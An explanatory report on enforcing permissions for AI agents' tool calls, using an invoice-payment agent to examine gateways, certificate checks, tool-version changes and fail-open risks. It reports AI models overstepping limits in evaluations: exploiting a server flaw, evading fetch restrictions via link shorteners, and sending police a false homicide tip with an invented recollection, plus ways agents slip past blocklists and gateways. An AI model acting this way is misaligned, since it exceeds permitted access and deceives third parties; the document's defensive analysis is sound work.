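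The Coalition for Secure AI disagrees with Zhou, who ties the credential to the tools so that a new tool cancels it. The Coalition deliberately separates identity from authority. An agent keeps a stable identity while its tools and model change, and a policy decides what it may do with its current tools and model. This is more flexible, since the agent could keep reading invoices while someone reviewed the new tool. But it protects the firm only if someone has written a rule about tools, such as "manifest = H1".

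## Enforcing the requirements at each tool call

A policy for the invoice agent has no effect until an enforcement point applies it. The enforcement point is a program between the agent and its tools that allows or refuses each call. According to Shen and colleagues, MCP clients have no built-in way to verify that a tool's manifest, code or behaviour is still what someone authorized. The firm has to add that check, and whom it must trust depends on where it adds the check.

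### Host, gateway or tool server

| Place | What it can observe | Whom the firm must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's host | Every call the model proposes | Whoever controls the agent's program and the computer it runs on |
| A gateway that relays calls | Calls and tool lists that pass through it | The gateway's operator, and the network rules that force calls through it |
| The tool server | Calls that reach this server, and the code it runs | The vendor |

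Metere's system, which blocks tools that aren't on the firm's list, runs in the host. It treats the host as trustworthy and the model as untrustworthy. This is reasonable if the danger is an invoice with hidden instructions, because the model can propose a call but can't rewrite the program that checks it unless one of its tools can edit files on the host. The system doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the host.

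Outsiders have found weaknesses in real hosts. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and several security flaws that vendors have since fixed. One flaw was in Claude Code, a coding agent that asks users whether they trust a project before it runs the project's code. Versions before 1.0.111 could run the code before the user answered. At the 2026 Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three coding agents on offer: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The rules required them to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, so tricking the model alone didn't count.

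A gateway runs separately from the agent, so an attacker who takes over the agent's program doesn't automatically control the checks. Zhou's gateway, a 520-line proxy, detected five kinds of attack and added an average of 0.12 milliseconds per call.

The tool server is the last place to stop a call, and the only one where a check can measure the code that will run. But the firm would be relying on the vendor to check itself. The server may also lack the firm's rules. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system turns this into a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service can validate that credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. The scope `payments:draft` likewise omits the manager's 5,000-euro limit.

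Some servers don't check authorization on every call. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes MCP servers that authorize a caller during setup, store the result and reuse it for later calls, even when someone else makes them.

Another approach builds enforcement into the protocol itself. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extended version of MCP that has a registry of verified participants and attaches information about identity, delegation and risk to every operation. The paper illustrates the design with examples. Adopting it would require changes to both clients and servers, whereas a firm can set up its own gateway without waiting for its vendors.

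### Four checks on one payment

Suppose the payment agent asks to pay the paper supplier 1,840 euros, and the firm's gateway holds the credential for the bank. Zhou's procedure has four steps:

1. **Certificate chain.** The gateway confirms that a root it trusts issued the top certificate. It tests every signature down to the payment agent's certificate and checks that no agent received wider limits than its parent.
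2. **Manifest hash.** It hashes the agent's current tools and compares the result with the approved hash, H1.
3. **Authority limits.** It checks that the agent's certificate allows credentials as sensitive as the bank's, which is in tier T2.
4. **Revocation.** It looks up whether anyone has revoked the agent's certificate.

If any step fails, the gateway refuses the call and gives the reason. The value of each step depends on who supplies the information:

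| Check | Information from outside the gateway | Supplier | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | The certificates | The agent | It may present another agent's certificates |
| Manifest hash | The current tools | Not specified | A compromised host may report the old tools |
| Authority limits | The credential's tier | The firm | Someone may have chosen the wrong tier |
| Revocation | The certificate's status | The issuer or a status service | The status may be old or unavailable |

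The agent can safely supply its own certificates because it can't forge the signatures. But it could copy another agent's certificates, and Zhou's published steps don't challenge the agent to prove it holds the matching private key. They also don't check whether the certificate has expired.

The second step is the weakest, because a compromised host can gain `update_supplier` and still report only the approved tools. The gateway can avoid this by requesting the tool list directly from the vendor's server, but it then relies on the vendor, which could still replace the code behind `draft_payment` unnoticed.

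Zhou writes the third step's condition for refusal as `credential.tier > max_tier`, but T1 is more sensitive than T2. A program that compared the digits would let an agent limited to T2 use a T1 credential, because 1 isn't greater than 2. The step also doesn't check the payment amount, so the gateway has to apply the firm's policy as well. If the certificate limits the agent to 60 calls an hour and the firm runs two gateways that count separately, the agent can make 120.

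The fourth step of Zhou's procedure looks up only the calling agent's certificate. If the firm revoked only the batch agent's certificate after a theft, the payment agent below it would still pass. The gateway should look up every certificate in the chain.

### A tool that changes after it passes

Even if all the information is correct, it may be out of date by the time the tool runs:

```
10:04:12   gateway gets hash H1 and approves the call
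10:04:13   vendor replaces the code behind draft_payment
10:04:14   server runs the new code
```

Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. It can last much longer than two seconds if a call waits for a person's approval.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, demonstrated the problem with real software releases. GitHub's MCP server has a tool that can create a repository (a store for a project's code) from a call that contains only a name. Version 1.4 makes the repository private by default, while version 1.3 makes it public. Suppose a model writes the call after reading the description from version 1.4, and the operator returns to version 1.3 while the call awaits approval. The call is still valid, but it now creates a public repository. Kim and Kang recorded the resulting requests without creating any real repositories.

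Fetching the tool list again wouldn't always reveal such a change. Two releases of a server for the version-control program Git had the same relevant description, but given the same input, the older one created a file in all three trials and the newer one refused.

Notices that a tool has changed may not help either. Kim and Kang tested Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, with an invented tool whose default recipient changed while calls awaited permission. The server sent a notice that its tools had changed, but Codex kept the original calls, and all 12 went to the new recipient.

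Short-lived permissions give a tool less time to change. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that issues a permission for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part is finished. A single-use payment credential, like the one in the Authority Protocol, goes further because it expires within seconds or minutes and matches only one set of payment details.

However, such a credential fixes a call's inputs but not the code that interprets them. Suppose `draft_payment` has an optional payment date. In one version an empty date means "wait for the manager", and in another it means "pay today". The call's hash is the same in both cases. The permission should therefore also name the tool's version, and the server should check that version immediately before acting. An easier precaution is to fill in every field. When Kim and Kang stated that the repository should be private, it stayed private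 in both versions.

Requiring the exact original version blocks many harmless calls after an update. Kim and Kang's design records the version when the model writes the call, along with at most one approved replacement. A reviewed analysis of the source code determines whether the replacement would have the same effect for that call. The gateway uses the replacement only after the original has been retired, and a final guard confirms which software is about to act.

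They compared four rules on six waiting calls. An update left three of the calls private and made the other three public:

| Rule | Harmless calls completed | Harmful calls completed |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Reject the new version for every call | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Accept the new version for every call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Judge each call separately | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

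The test covered only six calls. The design needs more trusted parts than an ordinary gateway, including the people who review the source code. It mainly addresses updates and routing mistakes, and a dishonest vendor that controlled the final guard could defeat it.

Single-use permissions also don't rule out paying twice. A service can recognise a repeated request if both attempts have the same identifier. But Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may respond to a timeout with a new plan that uses different inputs or a different tool. After a timeout on the 1,840-euro payment, the invoice agent might request two payments of 920 euros. These would look like new payments unless the gateway also compared invoice numbers.

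### Calls that avoid the gateway

A gateway can only block calls that pass through it. If the payment agent also has a copy of the bank credential, it can bypass the gateway and contact the bank directly. The simplest defence is to keep the credential only in the gateway, so the bank rejects anything the agent sends on its own. Zhou and Zhang describe a more restrictive design, SUDP, in which a custodian holds the credentials and executes only the operation that the user approved.

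The firm should also block the agent's other network connections. Otherwise, an agent with a code-running tool could send the firm's supplier records to an outsider without needing the bank credential. For agents that operate a web browser, a system called ceLLMate checks the browser's web requests instead of its clicks because, as Rashidi explains, an action that changes something on a website must eventually reach the site as a network request.

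An agent may also get a forbidden action past an enforcement point by expressing it differently. Rashidi reports on ShellSieve, a study that collected 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, used a language model to suggest ways around them, and ran the suggestions to test them. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass. A list of permitted tools is safer because anything the firm didn't think of stays blocked, although a permitted tool that runs arbitrary commands would bring the problem back.

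### Refusing or allowing when a check is unavailable

If the gateway can't complete a check, for example because the revocation service is down, it can fail closed (refuse the call) or fail open (allow it).

Metere's software has a strict edition and an open edition. If the strict edition can't fetch a server's signed document, it rejects the server. The open edition issues a warning and continues, to stay compatible with existing tools. Both record the decision in a hash-chained log.

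For payments, failing closed usually causes little disruption. If the revocation service were unavailable 0.1% of the time, a firm making 10,000 payments a year would have to delay about ten. If the gateway failed open, a thief with a revoked certificate could keep using it by blocking access to the revocation service. A warning might be enough when the agent is only reading an invoice.

In Zhou's procedure, a credential is either revoked or not revoked, and the procedure doesn't define what happens if the revocation check gets no response. A programmer could easily write a lookup that returns "not revoked" after a timeout, which would make the gateway fail open by accident.

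Refusing too often is also dangerous. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. The review found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its actions. If the firm's gateway frequently blocked legitimate payments, staff would have a reason to find a way around it.

### Zhou's seven attacks

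Zhou tested the whole framework on a research assistant made of five agents, which used live Claude models and made seven tool calls per run. Zhou then attacked it in seven ways and compared the results with those of OAuth and OpenTelemetry:

| Attack | How Zhou's framework detected it | OAuth | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent gains a tool | The tool isn't in the manifest | Missed | Missed |
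| An agent runs Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Sonnet 4 | The model's name doesn't match the certificate | Missed | Missed |
| An agent acts without a valid grant | There is no valid certificate chain | Missed | Missed |
| Someone alters a record | The hash chain breaks | Not applicable | Missed |
| Someone replaces a tool's code | The manifest hash changes | Missed | Missed |
| An agent delegates too many levels down | The depth limit is exceeded | Missed | Missed |
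| An agent returns an attacker's text | A second run of the model gives a different output | Missed | Missed |

The perfect score was predictable, because each attack breaks a rule that one of the checks was built to enforce. The failures of OAuth and OpenTelemetry were predictable too, since OAuth doesn't cover an agent's tools or model, and OpenTelemetry records events without checking whether they are allowed. A comparison with methods that have similar aims would have been more informative. For instance, Metere's list of permitted tools should also block an added tool. Zhou mentions two commercial gateways that check each call, Gravitee and Lasso, but didn't test either.

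The framework detected the switch to Haiku only because it had the model's true name. Replay might expose an agent that reported a false name, but the replay test was easy because the attacker's text had a character match of 0.00 with the declared model's output, far below the threshold of 0.85. In Zhou's separate study of repeatability, Claude Sonnet 4's outputs matched each other by only 0.823 on average, so an honest agent running Sonnet could often fail at that threshold.

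Zhou's 90 runs without an attack raised no false alarms, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.3% at 95% confidence. For a firm that processes 10,000 invoices a year, that would mean up to 330 false alarms. The tools can't have changed during these runs, because any change would have caused a refusal. The runs therefore didn't test harmless updates, which would probably cause most of the unwanted refusals in practice.

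The checks added about 10 milliseconds to a run of roughly 60 seconds, or less than 0.02%. Writing the signed records took 91% of that time. The percentage is small partly because the language models are slow, and the total has two important omissions:

- It can't include replay, which runs the model again and would take far longer than 10 milliseconds.
- The checks ran as a library in the assistant's own program, so it doesn't include the delay of contacting a separate gateway.

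The second omission also affects security. Because the checks ran inside the host, the test didn't show what would happen if an attacker took over the host and reported false information.

Zhou tested nine further scenarios as automated unit tests, which give software an invalid input and check that it responds correctly. Zhou says these tests "validate algorithm correctness, not resistance to real-world attackers". The two attacks based on injected instructions would still succeed, because the framework only traces them afterwards.

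### Outside tests and products in use

Zhou's tests are typical of the field in this respect. Rashidi found that every paper on isolating agents or controlling their access tested its defence against attacks its own authors had devised. One of these defences, the Open Agent Passport, applies a policy before each tool call. With a strict policy, the attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to zero, but the Passport's authors assumed that nobody could compromise the enforcement software. None of the papers compared an isolation system with an access-control system on the same set of attacks.

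Kim and Kang ran one of the few tests of someone else's gateway, ContextForge, which stores its own catalogue of tools. They had a model write calls from the catalogue's description of version 1.4 of GitHub's server, then replaced all the servers behind the gateway with version 1.3. The catalogue didn't change, and every waiting call would have created a public repository.

Some products check more than identity. Metere says the host-side system runs in production, where it checks a server's clearance and the name of each tool. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors models' behaviour in real time. It looks for attempts to escape or aggressively probe a testing environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

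### When the right model does the wrong thing

The four checks can't tell whether an approved agent is doing what its principal wanted. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported cases in which Claude models had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website;
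- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact.

In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was about the homicide. The model wrote in the tip that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description of the perpetrator. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for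 investigation.

Anthropic was running its own model with web access it had provided. Nothing in the published accounts suggests a stolen key, a substituted model or an unapproved tool, so Zhou's four checks would probably have passed. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions. But the company said the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

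An enforcement point could have applied the missing rule by allowing the model to read pages but refusing requests that submit data. The link-shortening cases show that such rules need careful wording, because a gateway that checks only the address in a call checks the shortening service's address, not that of the page behind the link. The gateway has to find the final destination before it allows or refuses the request, then confirm that the request goes there. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that makes both checks. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour.

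Agents also take unrequested actions in ordinary work. Rashidi cites a study of about 7,500 runs in which agents received harmless tasks. When the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorized to do, the share of Claude Code runs with unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agent's permissions allowed each of those actions.

The invoice agent could make the same kind of mistake. If asked to pay the paper supplier, it might find an unpaid furniture bill and pay that too. The certificates, tools and model would be in order, the account number would match the firm's books, and the amount might be within the limit. To stop the second payment, the gateway would need a permission that covers only the paper supplier's invoice, and would have to take the invoice number from the manager's instruction, not from the agent.
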